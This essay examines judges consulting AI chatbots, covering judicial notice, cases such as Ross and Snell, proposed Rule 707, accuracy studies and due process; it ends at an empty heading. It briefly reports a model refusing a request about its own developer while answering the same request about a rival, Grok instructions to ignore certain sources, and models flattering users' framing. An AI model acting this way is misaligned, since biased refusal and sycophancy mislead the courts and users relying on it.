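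Two years later the American Bar Association largely sided with Hamilton. Its Formal Opinion 478 (2017) advises judges not to gather adjudicative facts online unless the facts qualify for judicial notice, and not to look for facts that the parties could easily supply. Judges may still read about a subject in general. The opinion interprets the Model Code's ban on judges investigating facts, and it predates ChatGPT by five years. Its reasoning applies equally to search engines and chatbots, so asking either one the question about clay would go against the opinion.

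### ChatGPT and the dog in the hot car

Niya Ross left her dog in a parked car in Washington, with the windows open a few inches, on a day when the temperature reached 98°F. She was gone for about an hour and twenty minutes, and firefighters freed the dog about halfway through that time. A trial judge convicted Ross of animal cruelty. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the D.C. Court of Appeals reversed the conviction by two votes to one.

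The trial judge had taken judicial notice of that day's temperature from a National Weather Service printout, an ordinary use of the procedure. But nobody had measured the temperature inside the car. An animal control officer testified that a longer stay could have killed the dog, but that the dog "looked fine" when he arrived. The prosecution argued that everybody knows a dog would suffer in those conditions. Judge Vijay Shanker, writing for the majority, replied that a court can use common sense to draw conclusions from evidence, but not to replace missing evidence. Shade and open windows might have kept this car cool enough.

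Judge Joshua Deahl thought the danger to the dog was obvious. In his dissent, he reported asking ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for an hour and twenty minutes at 98°F with the windows slightly down. ChatGPT answered yes, "very harmful". He then asked about the facts of an older case, in which the court had reversed a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for about five hours at 25°F, and the answer amounted to "it depends". Deahl wrote that the difference between the two answers matched his own common sense.

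He argued only that a belief is somewhat more likely to be common knowledge if it is true, and much less likely if it is false. He wrote that ChatGPT "definitely" does not measure common knowledge, since it could also tell him that the 41st element is niobium, which few people know. He also had his three law clerks ask the same question, and each got an answer beginning with "Yes".

The majority shared his doubts and ran its own test. In an earlier case, the court had held that prosecutors failed to prove that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT valued such a car at $3,000 to $5,000, so its confident answer was no guide to what the court accepts as proof. When Deahl asked again and added the words "beyond a reasonable doubt", ChatGPT said it depended on things like mileage and condition, so each side had found a wording that produced the answer it wanted.

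*Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) describes the majority as rejecting ChatGPT as a guide to common knowledge and Deahl as using it to support his position. This overstates the judges' disagreement, which was about the dog and about how much a true answer adds to what a judge already believes.

Deahl's prompt left out the shade that the majority thought important. Ross's lawyer would surely have asked him to add it, and the prosecutors would have pointed to video that, in Deahl's view, showed the car facing directly into the sun. Neither side could do so, because the judges asked the AI their questions after the parties had finished arguing.

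The D.C. Court of Appeals majority did much the same thing with ordinary websites. It cited a Department of Energy page for the claim that air under trees can be up to 25°F cooler than air above nearby blacktop, and calculated that the car might have been at 73°F. That calculation starts from the reading on the police car's thermometer and assumes it was taken in the air above hot blacktop. The majority said that it was not relying on such pages and that "adversarial testing at trial could well have debunked them". The warning is fair, but the pages still make the majority's doubt look more reasonable to anyone who reads them.

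Judge John Howard joined the majority and wrote separately about AI. He approved of how both colleagues had used it because they asked general questions and delegated nothing. He was more concerned about confidentiality. A judge who uploads briefs to a tool that trains on its users' data could reveal who is on a panel before the court announces it.

### Whether an AI answer could ever qualify

Arguably, an AI answer can never satisfy Rule 201, because the rule requires a source of unquestionable accuracy and a model is not a source. It generates text that may or may not match what a source contains. But a model can point to a source. If the trial judge in Ross's case had asked a chatbot for the temperature and followed its link to the National Weather Service, he could have taken judicial notice of the Weather Service's figure, because the chatbot would only have helped him find it.

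The argument is nearly right, but "never" needs some defence. Software output can qualify, as when federal judges have taken notice of places and distances shown on Google Maps. Models also answer many factual questions correctly almost every time, and nobody would seriously dispute the answer about niobium. But we are sure of that answer because every chemistry textbook has a periodic table, so a judge could cite the textbook. A party can reasonably question an AI answer that the judge cannot check against anything else, so whenever an answer is good enough to notice, the judge has a better source to cite.

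An AI answer is no better as proof that people generally know something. Models train on both specialist writing and everyday conversation, and a fluent answer doesn't show which it came from. The rule also concerns what people know in one court's territory, which a model trained on text from everywhere is poorly suited to measure.

Following the link does not remove every problem. Suppose the chatbot had sent the judge in the wall case to an engineering manual whose accuracy is beyond question, and the manual said that clay takes years to push over a properly drained wall. That statement would not apply to a wall with a blocked drain, as the engineer could have explained at a hearing on judicial notice. The hearing would therefore still be needed even if the model always found genuine sources.

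### "Landscaping" and "physically restrained"

Judges have been most open about asking AI models what words mean. Kevin Newsom sits on the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and believes that courts should give legal texts their ordinary meaning. In his court's *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a landscaper had sunk a trampoline into a client's garden, a girl was hurt on it, and his insurer refused to defend him because the policy covered only "landscaping". Newsom found that the dictionaries disagreed. When he looked at photographs of the trampoline, he felt that it wasn't landscaping, but he couldn't say why.

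A clerk then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The answer covered changes to land for practical as well as decorative purposes, including paths and fences. Asked directly whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, ChatGPT answered that it can be. Google's Bard gave a less definite answer. None of this affected the outcome. The landscaper lost because he had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational equipment.

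Newsom set out his questions and the answers in a separate opinion, and recommended such disclosure as a best practice. He pointed out that judges who choose one dictionary definition over another seldom explain how they chose. He also came to think his second question was a mistake, because models are better suited to describing how people use a word than to applying it to a particular case.

Newsom ran his next experiment more carefully, in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Deleon* (2024). A robber had pointed a gun at a shop cashier for about a minute without touching him. Earlier decisions obliged the court to treat the cashier as "physically restrained", which meant a longer sentence for the robber. Newsom accepted that he was bound by those decisions but thought they were wrong. He had noticed that Claude gave slightly different answers when he asked it the same question twice,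 so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of the phrase ten times each, in a new chat each time, and printed the answers in an appendix.

He found that they shared a "common core" of tangible force, applied by someone's body or by a device such as handcuffs. The small differences no longer worried him because, he reasoned, people asked what the phrase means would also word their answers differently while broadly agreeing.

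He printed the answers, so anyone can check his summary, which slightly oversimplifies them. At least three of Claude's ten answers list blocking someone's path as a form of physical restraint, and a person can do that without touching anyone or using a device. The prosecution could have built an argument on that if it had seen the answers before the court ruled.

Asking a model the same question ten times is also a weaker test than it seems. Scher summarises work by Jonathan Choi, a law professor, who argues that differences between repeated answers mostly reflect randomness built into the product, not how sure the model is. Choi put identical questions about ordinary meaning to eight models and found almost no agreement, with an agreement score of 0.051 compared with 0.285 for 1,007 people. When he gave GPT-4o more than 2,000 slightly different wordings of a legal question, it was sometimes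 completely confident of one answer and sometimes of the opposite.

Newsom's three models agreed and Choi's eight did not, perhaps because they were doing different tasks. Newsom asked for a definition, while Choi's method has the models answer yes or no to a disputed reading. Definitions tend to agree about clear cases, such as handcuffs, but people go to court over the unclear ones.

Scher's own experiment compared GPT-4 Turbo with eight rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He asked the model about each disputed text in 100 different wordings. The model and the court disagreed in four cases about whether the text was ambiguous. In a case about whether Amazon had to pay workers for time spent in security queues, the model's confidence scores clustered around 0, 50 and 100, depending on the wording. The rulings may not be a good benchmark, since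 the judges also considered precedent and government agencies' views, which the prompts mostly left out. Both studies used models now several generations old, and newer ones may be more consistent. To test that, a judge would have to reword the question rather than just repeat it.

### Whether judges may research meaning alone

Newsom's defenders can easily answer any complaint based on Rule 201. The meaning of a statute is a question of law, and judges have always researched the law themselves, including by consulting dictionaries without telling anyone beforehand. How people use a word is at most a legislative fact, so neither Rule 201 nor the ban on investigating the facts of a case applies to it.

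This describes the rule correctly, but it protects less than it appears to. In *Snell* the disputed word was in a private insurance policy. Judges usually interpret a clear contract as a matter of law, but when a contract is ambiguous, what the parties meant often becomes a question of fact, settled on evidence. The more outside help a judge needs with a word in a contract, the more likely the word is ambiguous.

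The form of the question matters too. Asking whether water from the homeowner's blocked drain was a "flood" is asking about her claim, even if it is called a question of meaning. Newsom's regret about his trampoline question suggests he would agree.

Davis's reasons for leaving legislative facts unregulated also fit this use of AI poorly. He thought that parties have no special knowledge of general facts. That may be true of how Americans use the word "landscaping", but a party can easily run the judge's question again with different wording and show that the answer changes. A lawyer can also prepare for whatever definition the judge may find in a dictionary, because both sides can read it before the hearing, but an AI answer doesn't exist until the judge types the question. So although Rule 201 does not require a judge to let the parties comment on an AI answer about meaning, there are good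 reasons to do it. It would take a short order and a few days' wait.

### Who shapes what a model says about meaning

Curl and colleagues would rule out the practice. Newsom defends it because models learn from hundreds of billions of words of ordinary writing and can therefore predict how ordinary people use language. Curl and colleagues reply that this describes only the first stage of training. After that stage, a model might respond to "What is landscaping?" with more questions or an insult, as internet commenters do. Companies then train it further on examples of good answers, written by a small number of researchers and contract workers and increasingly by other models. This makes the model useful but also moves its language away from ordinary usage. Users noticed, for instance, that ChatGPT wrote "delve" far more often than Americans do. Curl and colleagues trace this to workers in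 Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is common in formal English.

Companies can also change a model's answers deliberately. xAI's Grok 3 at one point had instructions to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. When Curl and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini for examples of legislation that could inspire a law aimed at companies like OpenAI, it refused, but it answered the same request about Anthropic. The researchers fear that a company could as easily make a model interpret a contract or statute in the company's favour, and that nobody outside the company would be able to tell.

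None of this evidence concerns definitions. A model that overuses "delve" may still define it correctly, and users can see when a model refuses to answer. Curl and colleagues give no example of a company changing how its model defines a word to win a case, and Newsom doubts that a company would damage its own product over a single lawsuit. He suggests asking several companies' models, which is a good safeguard against interference by one company but does not help if all the companies train their models on similar examples that move them away from ordinary usage in the same direction. His other reassurance, that nobody can tamper with training data after its cutoff date, is weaker because the Grok instructions were not part of the training data, and a company can rewrite such instructions on the morning of a hearing.

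Private companies also publish dictionaries, and their editors exercise plenty of judgment. But a dictionary printed before a dispute began cannot have been altered to influence it, and both sides can read the same entry. An AI answer comes closer to that standard if the judge asks only for a general definition, uses several models and shows the parties the results before ruling. Newsom did the first two, but he published everything only after the case was over.

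## Is an AI answer expert opinion that nobody has tested?

Courts usually learn from an engineer's testimony how fast waterlogged clay can push over a wall. In an American federal court, the side that calls the engineer must first persuade the judge that her opinion is reliable, and the other side may then question her about it. The judge in the wall case got the same kind of opinion from a chatbot and skipped both steps.

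### What an expert has to show

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence contains the expert reliability standard, the test that expert opinion must pass before a court may rely on it. Much of its modern meaning comes from the Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. Many courts had until then asked only whether scientists in the field generally accepted a method. *Daubert* told trial judges to examine the method themselves, and suggested five questions:

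1. Has anyone tested the method, or could they?
2. Have other specialists reviewed it, usually through publication?
3. How often does it give wrong answers?
4. Do any standards control how people use it?
5. Do specialists in the field generally accept it?

An expert need not do well on all five. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court held that the judge's duty also covers experts who rely on skill or experience instead of science. A tyre had burst, killing a passenger, and the family's expert blamed a defect after looking at and feeling the tyre. The Court accepted that tyre experts can learn from such an inspection, but it asked whether this expert's version of the method could support his conclusion about this tyre, and it upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude him.

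Since December 2023, Rule 702 has stated that whoever offers an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not helps the court, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the rule was changed because many courts had left these requirements for the jury to weigh, when the judge should have settled them before the jury heard the expert. Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules.

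### The five questions put to the answer about clay

*Kumho* matters a great deal for AI because people defending an AI answer tend to cite the model's general performance. The table separates that performance from the one answer the judge read.

| Question | The model in general | The answer about clay |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers and researchers run models on large sets of questions with known answers | Nobody checked it against a textbook or a real wall |
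| Peer review | Journals publish studies, often after newer models have replaced the ones studied | Only the judge read it |
| Error rate | Known for some kinds of question | Unknown |
| Standards | The developer sets the model's instructions and can change them | The judge chose the wording and asked once |
| Acceptance | Many professions use models, mostly for work that someone then checks | Few engineers would explain a collapse without asking about drainage |

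A good model does fairly well in the middle column. The answer about clay fails almost everything in the right-hand column. It would fail even if the model were excellent, because the judge never mentioned the drain.

Human experts may be untested too. An engineer who has inspected 300 fallen walls has no published error rate, and courts hear from people like her every day. But she must explain how her experience leads to her conclusion, and she can say what would change her mind. If the homeowner's lawyer asked her about a blocked drain, she would probably revise her estimate on the spot. A chatbot probably would too, if someone on the homeowner's side could ask it the same question.

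### Experts who checked their work with AI

Courts have begun to apply these tests to experts who use AI. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York case about a family trust, an expert calculated what the trust lost because its trustee kept a property in the Bahamas instead of selling it. He had checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, but could not recall his prompt or say what sources Copilot had used. The judge then tried a similar calculation on three court computers, asking Copilot what $250,000 in a particular index fund would have grown to by 2021, and got $949,070, $948,209 and about $951,000.

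The highest and lowest figures are about 0.3% apart, close enough for a rough check. But past share prices don't change, so the same question should have produced the same figure each time. Nobody could say which of the three figures, if any, was right. Three identical answers would not have proved the figure right either, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

In *Weber*, the judge rejected the expert's damages figures, partly for reasons unrelated to AI. He had heard no evidence that Copilot was reliable in general, let alone for this calculation. He also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can hold a hearing on whether to admit it. The judge did not apply *Daubert*, because New York's state courts still use the older test of general acceptance, but his concerns would be relevant under either test.

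A federal court in New York was more lenient in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight* (2025). The head of a splitting maul, a heavy tool for chopping logs, had come off its handle and injured the user. The user's expert had asked ChatGPT about the best way to fix a head to a handle, and the manufacturer's side wanted the expert excluded for it. The court let him testify because he had consulted ChatGPT only after writing his report, which rested on decades of experience in joining different materials.

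The expert in *Ferlito* could have defended his opinion without ChatGPT, whereas the judge in the wall case had no opinion about clay until the chatbot supplied one. A judge who works out an answer from the evidence and then checks it with a model is in a better position, although the model's agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right if the model tends to agree with its user. Both experts also had to answer questions about their use of AI because they were witnesses, but lawyers cannot question a judge in the same way.

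### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when a human expert relies on AI. It is less clear what happens when a non-expert witness just reports what the machine produced. Furman gives the example of facial recognition results presented by someone who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. A party could use such a witness to avoid proving reliability.

Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap. The version published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The public could comment until February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) noted in the papers for its May meeting that it had heard testimony at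 two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

Commenters disagreed on many points. Some thought there was no problem yet to solve, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Commenters also disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admitted without an expert to explain it. Most considered the term "machine-generated" too broad.

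On 7 May 2026 the committee declined to move the rule forward and revised it instead. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence, requires the party offering the evidence to give notice, and expects that party to provide an expert except in "exceptional circumstances". A draft note lists what judges should look at. Several items resemble the *Daubert* questions, but they suit software better:

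- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case;
- what records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether the other side can get access to it;
- whether the other side has learned enough about how and why it works.

According to the note, a court should usually find a system unreliable if nobody can explain it, but an expert may overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and citing validation studies with low error rates.

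A popular chatbot would do fairly well on independent evaluation and access, since outside researchers test the leading models and anyone can open an account. But the answer about clay would fail on validation, and it would also fail on records if the judge didn't save the conversation.

In June 2026 the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafters, sent the proposal back for more study, Proskauer reports. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years away from taking effect, or mid-2029 at the earliest. The drafters scheduled a symposium with technology experts for October. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged them to ask there whether anyone can properly test admitted AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules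 project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, prefers a different solution, described in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant committed the crime. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would generally keep it out, because witnesses usually can't repeat what someone else told them. Bellin would extend that rule and its exceptions to AI statements, so courts could still admit some of them.

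Furman's committee doubts that the hearsay rule applies to AI now, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine a machine. That is a fair reading of the existing rule, but it can equally support Bellin's amendment. Courts distrust a neighbour's remark when the neighbour isn't there to answer questions, and a chatbot can never be questioned in the way a witness can.

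### Judges who consult AI alone

Rule 702, proposed Rule 707 and Bellin's hearsay rule would not have helped the homeowner, because they restrict what a party may put before the court. Under the revised Rule 707, the insurer would have had to give notice and, ordinarily, call an expert to have a claims manager read out the chatbot's answer about clay. But the judge could get the same answer by typing a question, and none of these rules would require him to tell anyone.

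This strange gap in protection exists because the drafters assumed that parties would offer evidence, opponents would object to it and the judge would decide whether to let it in. Courts are often more relaxed about expert evidence when there is no jury, because they trust judges to give weak evidence little weight. That trust makes some sense when the judge has heard both sides attack the evidence, but the judge in the wall case had heard nothing that might have made him doubt the answer.

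Rule 706 already gives federal judges a proper way to get expert help. A court may appoint its own expert, on a party's request or on its own initiative. The judge first asks the parties for any reasons not to appoint one, and may invite them to suggest names. He must give the expert her instructions either in writing, with a copy on the court file, or at a conference that the parties can attend. The expert must tell the parties what she finds. Either side may question her under oath before trial, call her as a witness and cross-examine her. In most civil cases the parties pay her, in shares that the judge sets.

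Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, has proposed using Rule 706 for AI. His interest in the technology comes from research on what ordinary people think is reasonable, which judges often decide by intuition. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025), he repeated three published studies of lay judgment with AI models instead of human volunteers, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Each decision came from a new session with a randomly assigned version of the facts, so the model could not adjust one answer to match another. The models reproduced several patterns in human judgment that legal textbooks would not predict. For example, they judged hidden fees to be more enforceable than fair, as people do. They were better at identifying which considerations matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters.

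Rule 706 could work well for deciding what "flood" means in the homeowner's policy. A court-appointed expert could put the clause to several models in hundreds of separate sessions, vary the wording of her prompts, and file the prompts and answers. The homeowner's lawyer could then ask her why none of the prompts mentioned drains, and have her run them again with drains included.

The rule would need some adapting. A court may appoint only an expert who agrees to serve, which a model cannot do, so a person would have to accept the job and run the model. That person might be skilled at writing prompts but know nothing about soil, so for the question about clay, the judge would do better to appoint an engineer, who could use any software she likes. Appointments also cost money and take weeks, so few judges would make one to settle a point that a chatbot answers in ten seconds. But the judge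 could give the parties the rule's basic protections at much less expense by circulating his question and the answer for comment.

### How often models get legal questions right

If models were almost always right, the lack of testing might not matter much. The main difficulty in measuring their accuracy is finding legal questions with known answers. Scher's experiment was also too small to give a useful error rate. GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the Ninth Circuit in four of eight cases, which, on ordinary statistical assumptions, is compatible with a true disagreement rate from about 16% to 84%.

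In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) found a way to mark predictions about contract disputes as right or wrong. They took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had agreed on, and described a dispute that the clause would settle. They then asked people and AI models to predict the result from the rest of the contract, choosing from four options, and checked the answers against the hidden clause.

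The main experiment used three contracts. One let a talent agency keep its commission if a rapper's show did not take place. Another entitled lawyers to their fee if a client settled without their knowledge. The third let a bottle maker charge a tea company for bottles it had made based on that company's forecast. Six models newer than Scher's each did the exercise 20 times.

| Who answered | Correct about the hidden clause |
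|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25% |
| 465 members of the public | 55% |
| 48 lawyers and judges | 59% |
| Six AI models | 88.3% |

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got everything right, and the weakest, GLM 5.1, scored 70%. Newer models would probably do better. The exercise used only three contracts, but the six models also did well when Arbel and Hoffman repeated it with 119 recent commercial contracts, averaging 87%. Most of those contracts became public after two of the models had finished training, and those two did just as well on the contracts they could not have seen.

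The models did much worse on one follow-up question. The hidden clause in the bottle contract let the maker charge either current prices or the cost of raw materials plus storage. In 84 runs, a model correctly said that the tea company had to pay, and the researchers then asked how much. All 84 answers were wrong, and 81 of them gave the price printed elsewhere in the contract. People did far better. Arbel and Hoffman suspect that the models relied too heavily on the section that lists prices.

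A judge who repeatedly put the question to several models, as Judge Newsom did with "physically restrained", would have had no warning of the error, because the answers would have agreed almost perfectly on the wrong price.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, tested how precedent and sympathy for the defendant affected GPT-4o's decisions in a war crimes appeal. Other researchers had earlier given the same appeal to 31 federal judges. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which had no legal relevance, and whether the precedent favoured upholding or reversing his conviction. The judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and gave the precedent less weight than it called for. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's personality, as law students had done in the same experiment. Other models mostly behaved the same way.

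This is good evidence that a model can disregard an irrelevant detail that sways experienced judges. It does not provide an error rate, because lawyers disagree about whether a good judge should always apply precedent so mechanically. Posner and Saran ask whether the model was a better judge or a worse one. They also tested only one dispute, with complete briefs from both sides, whereas the judge in the wall case gave the chatbot one sentence.

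### How the question can change the answer

GPT-4o ignored sympathetic details in the case file, but a model's tendency to please its user can still distort an answer. Arbel used separate sessions partly because a model may treat two situations differently if the prompt implies that it should.

Arbel and Hoffman measured a mild form of the effect with a larger group of 145 contracts. They asked the model about each dispute twice, in separate sessions, first whether one party should win and then whether the other should. The two answers were consistent about 85% of the time. In the other 15% or so, the answers implied that both parties should win or that both should lose. One answer had to be wrong in those cases, so a judge who asked only one of the questions would have got a right or wrong answer depending on which party he named.

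These prompts were neutral apart from naming one party. A judge's prompt may favor one side much more strongly, for instance by describing the insurer's evidence in detail and the homeowner's in a sentence. The experiments didn't measure how often that would change the result, but 15% seems a low estimate.

A judge can guard against this by opening a new chat and asking the question the other way round. If the model agrees with both versions, he should ignore its answers. The check takes a minute and is worth doing, but it can't catch a mistake the model makes however he words the question, as with the price of the bottles, or supply a fact he doesn't know to include.

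### Whether high accuracy makes testing unnecessary

There is a serious argument for relying on models without all this procedure. Judges already use their own hunches about clay or contracts, and nobody tests those. On the hidden clauses, the models were right 88% of the time and lawyers 59%. If judges guess about as well as lawyers, following the model would produce many more correct decisions, and requiring hearings would lead fewer judges to use it.

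The average doesn't show where the models made mistakes. Arbel and Hoffman had a model sort their 119 clauses into those that followed the usual practice or legal default and those that departed from it. The six models scored 93.6% on the usual clauses and 59.8% on the unusual ones. They scored 98% on promissory notes, which are mostly standard, and 61% on indemnification clauses, which people negotiate. The sorting was rough, but the pattern fits another of their results. In the main experiment, the models still scored 68% with no contract to read, so a good part of their success came from knowing what contracts normally say.

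People have less reason to go to court over a term that means what everyone expects. If half of the disputes that reach a judge involved unusual clauses, the same models would be right about 77% of the time (the average of 93.6% and 59.8%), not 87%. On disputes that Arbel and Hoffman singled out as hard because other models had got them wrong, the models chose the right winner 49% of the time even when given the contract, which is no better than chance. Because the disputes were selected this way, the figure is a poor guide to litigation in general. But a party with an unusual contract has good reason to want to see the AI's answer before the judge relies on it.

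Consulting more models helps, but less than it would if their mistakes were independent. If the six models each had a 13% error rate and made mistakes independently, all six would miss the same contract about once in 200,000. In fact, all six missed the same contract five times in 119. Agreement was still a good sign in this test. All six gave the same answer on 89 contracts, and that answer was right on 87 of them. But a judge would find it hard to tell those 87 from the other two, or from the bottle contract, and the people best placed to do so are usually the ones who made the deal.

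The comparison with lawyers is also limited, because the lawyers in the experiment read a stranger's contract without any background, while lawyers in a real case have talked to their clients, seen the emails and read the other side's brief. None of these experiments compared a model's answer alone with the same answer after both sides had a chance to criticise it, which is the useful comparison for a court.

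General accuracy would not have helped the homeowner either, because a statement that is true of most walls can still be wrong about one with a blocked drain.

Although Arbel and Hoffman report the best results, they want judges to treat a model's prediction as "ordinary, contestable evidence" rather than take it on trust. They also suggest that contracts include a "Choice of Model" clause. This could stop each side from picking the model it likes best, although the two sides would still have to agree on the prompt. The clause would suit two companies with lawyers better than the homeowner, because her insurer writes the policy and would probably choose the model too.

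## The right to know the material used against you and to answer it

American law has separate rules for private calls to outsiders, judicial notice and expert opinion, but they all generally give a party a chance to respond. The principle behind them is that people should be able to see and answer whatever may decide their case. This principle is part of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, so it can protect someone even where no specific rule does.

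### A death sentence and a confidential report

The leading American case began in Florida in 1973, when a man named Gardner beat his wife to death. The jury convicted him of murder and advised a life sentence. The judge instead sentenced him to death, explaining that he had relied partly on a background report he had ordered from the state's probation service. Part of the report was confidential, and neither side's lawyers had seen that part. Florida's highest court upheld the sentence, although the record it reviewed did not include the confidential pages.

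In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside Gardner's sentence. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that Florida had denied Gardner due process by relying on information that he "had no opportunity to deny or explain". Only three justices signed that opinion, but William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall wrote separately that they also saw a denial of due process, so five of the nine justices agreed on that point.

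Florida had defended the secrecy on four grounds: informants speak more freely in confidence, disclosure causes delay, a defendant who reads a psychiatric report may be harder to rehabilitate, and judges can be trusted with secret information. Only the arguments about delay and trust apply to AI advice, because a chatbot answers just as freely when its answers will be disclosed, and the homeowner is not being rehabilitated. On delay, Stevens replied that a judge can disregard the disputed material, or spend the time if the point is important. He rejected the argument about trust because it assumed that lawyers don't help a judge work out what the facts mean.

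Florida also proposed a more limited remedy, sending the confidential pages to its highest court for a proper review. Stevens refused because Gardner's lawyer might have changed the trial judge's mind if he had seen the pages in time. The same objection applies to judges who, like Kevin Newsom, reveal their exchanges with AI models only in their rulings.

Florida's experience after the ruling suggests that the principle is hard to enforce by questioning judges afterward. The state's highest court told trial judges in older death penalty cases to say whether they had considered anything the defendant did not know about. The judge in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alford v. Florida* (1978) said he had not. The judge in the Supreme Court of Florida's *Funchess v. State* (1979) said the same, but when asked to clarify, he said he had had a confidential part of the report before him. His first answer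 may have meant that he gave that part no weight. Judges who have to recall an old conversation with a chatbot will probably answer no more reliably.

### The English and French versions

English lawyers call the principle natural justice. *Kanda v Government of the Federation of Malaya* (1962) concerned a police inspector who lost his job after disciplinary proceedings. The officer who decided his case had a board of inquiry's report containing damaging material about him, and the inspector had never seen it. The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Malaya, held that he had not had a reasonable opportunity to answer the charge. Lord Denning, who gave the judgment, added that it is enough that hidden material might have done harm, and that a court will not ask whether it did.

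This suits AI advice well because people are poor judges of what influenced them. The judge in the wall case could sincerely say that he would have ruled for the insurer anyway, and nobody could prove him wrong.

Under the French principle of contradiction, set out in Article 16 of the Code of Civil Procedure, judges may use only arguments and documents that the parties were able to debate. The article also requires a judge who thinks of a new legal ground to invite the parties' comments before basing a decision on it. American law has no general rule requiring this.

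Suppose the judge read in a chatbot's answer that a statute nobody had mentioned made the insurer's exclusion void. In France he would have to put the statute to both sides. This would protect them from a bad legal argument, since the insurer could explain why the statute didn't apply. But he would not have to tell them that he had found it with a chatbot, which product he had used, or what else he had read in its answers.

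### Weighing the value of notice against its cost

The principle does not settle how much procedure a person should get. American courts usually decide that with a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case of 1976. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that the government owed him a hearing before it stopped the payments. The Court weighed:

1. what the person stands to lose;
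2. the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it;
3. the cost of the safeguard to the government and the public.

Eldridge lost *Mathews*, mainly because he could have a full hearing later. But the agency had already let him see the file, told him why it planned to stop the payments and allowed him to reply in writing. So he had more chance to respond than the homeowner did.

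Some invented numbers show how the test might apply to AI advice. Suppose judges consult a model in 1,000 decisions, and it gives wrong advice on a point that matters in 10% of them. Before ruling, the judges send the parties the question they asked and the model's answer. The parties catch 30% of the wrong answers, and each notice takes a total of one hour across everyone involved. The first row of the table gives the result, and the other rows each change some of the assumptions.

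| Invented scenario | Wrong answers | Errors caught | Hours spent | Hours per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge discloses question and answer | 100 | 30 | 1,000 | 33 |
| Same, but each notice takes two hours | 100 | 30 | 2,000 | 67 |
| Judge says only that he used AI; this takes 12 minutes, and parties catch 1% of errors | 100 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Judge discloses question and answer, but only 1% of the advice is wrong | 10 | 3 | 1,000 | 333 |

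The last column is the hours per notice divided by the product of the share of wrong answers and the share caught. Doubling the hours has the same effect as halving either share. A notice will seldom take less than a few minutes or more than a few hours, but the share caught can fall to almost nothing if the notice gives the parties nothing to check. In the third row, the bare notice takes a fifth as many hours as the full one, but six times as many hours for each wrong answer caught.

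So where models make a fair number of mistakes, whether notice is worth sending depends mainly on the share of those mistakes that parties catch. If a model is only correcting grammar, it makes so few mistakes that notice isn't worth sending. On harder questions, the share of wrong answers can be large, as it was for the unusual clauses in the hidden-clause experiment.

Whether 33 hours is worth spending depends on what the person stands to lose. It is far too much for a dispute over a $300 repair bill and very little when someone faces several years in prison. The calculation also leaves out objections to good advice. The models gave 900 right answers in the first row, and if lawyers talked judges out of 30 of them, that would equal the number of errors caught. Rejecting a right answer is usually less harmful than it sounds, because the judge still has the evidence and may reach the right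 result from it.

The calculation counts only accuracy. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas wrote that due process aims at decisions that are "both fair and accurate". One case he cited was *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), in which the Supreme Court held that pupils suspended without a proper hearing could recover damages even if they had deserved the suspension, but no more than one dollar unless they proved some further injury. Similarly, a homeowner whose wall really had been failing for years would still have a complaint about the chatbot, though courts might award little for it.

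### Secret formulas in Wisconsin and Houston

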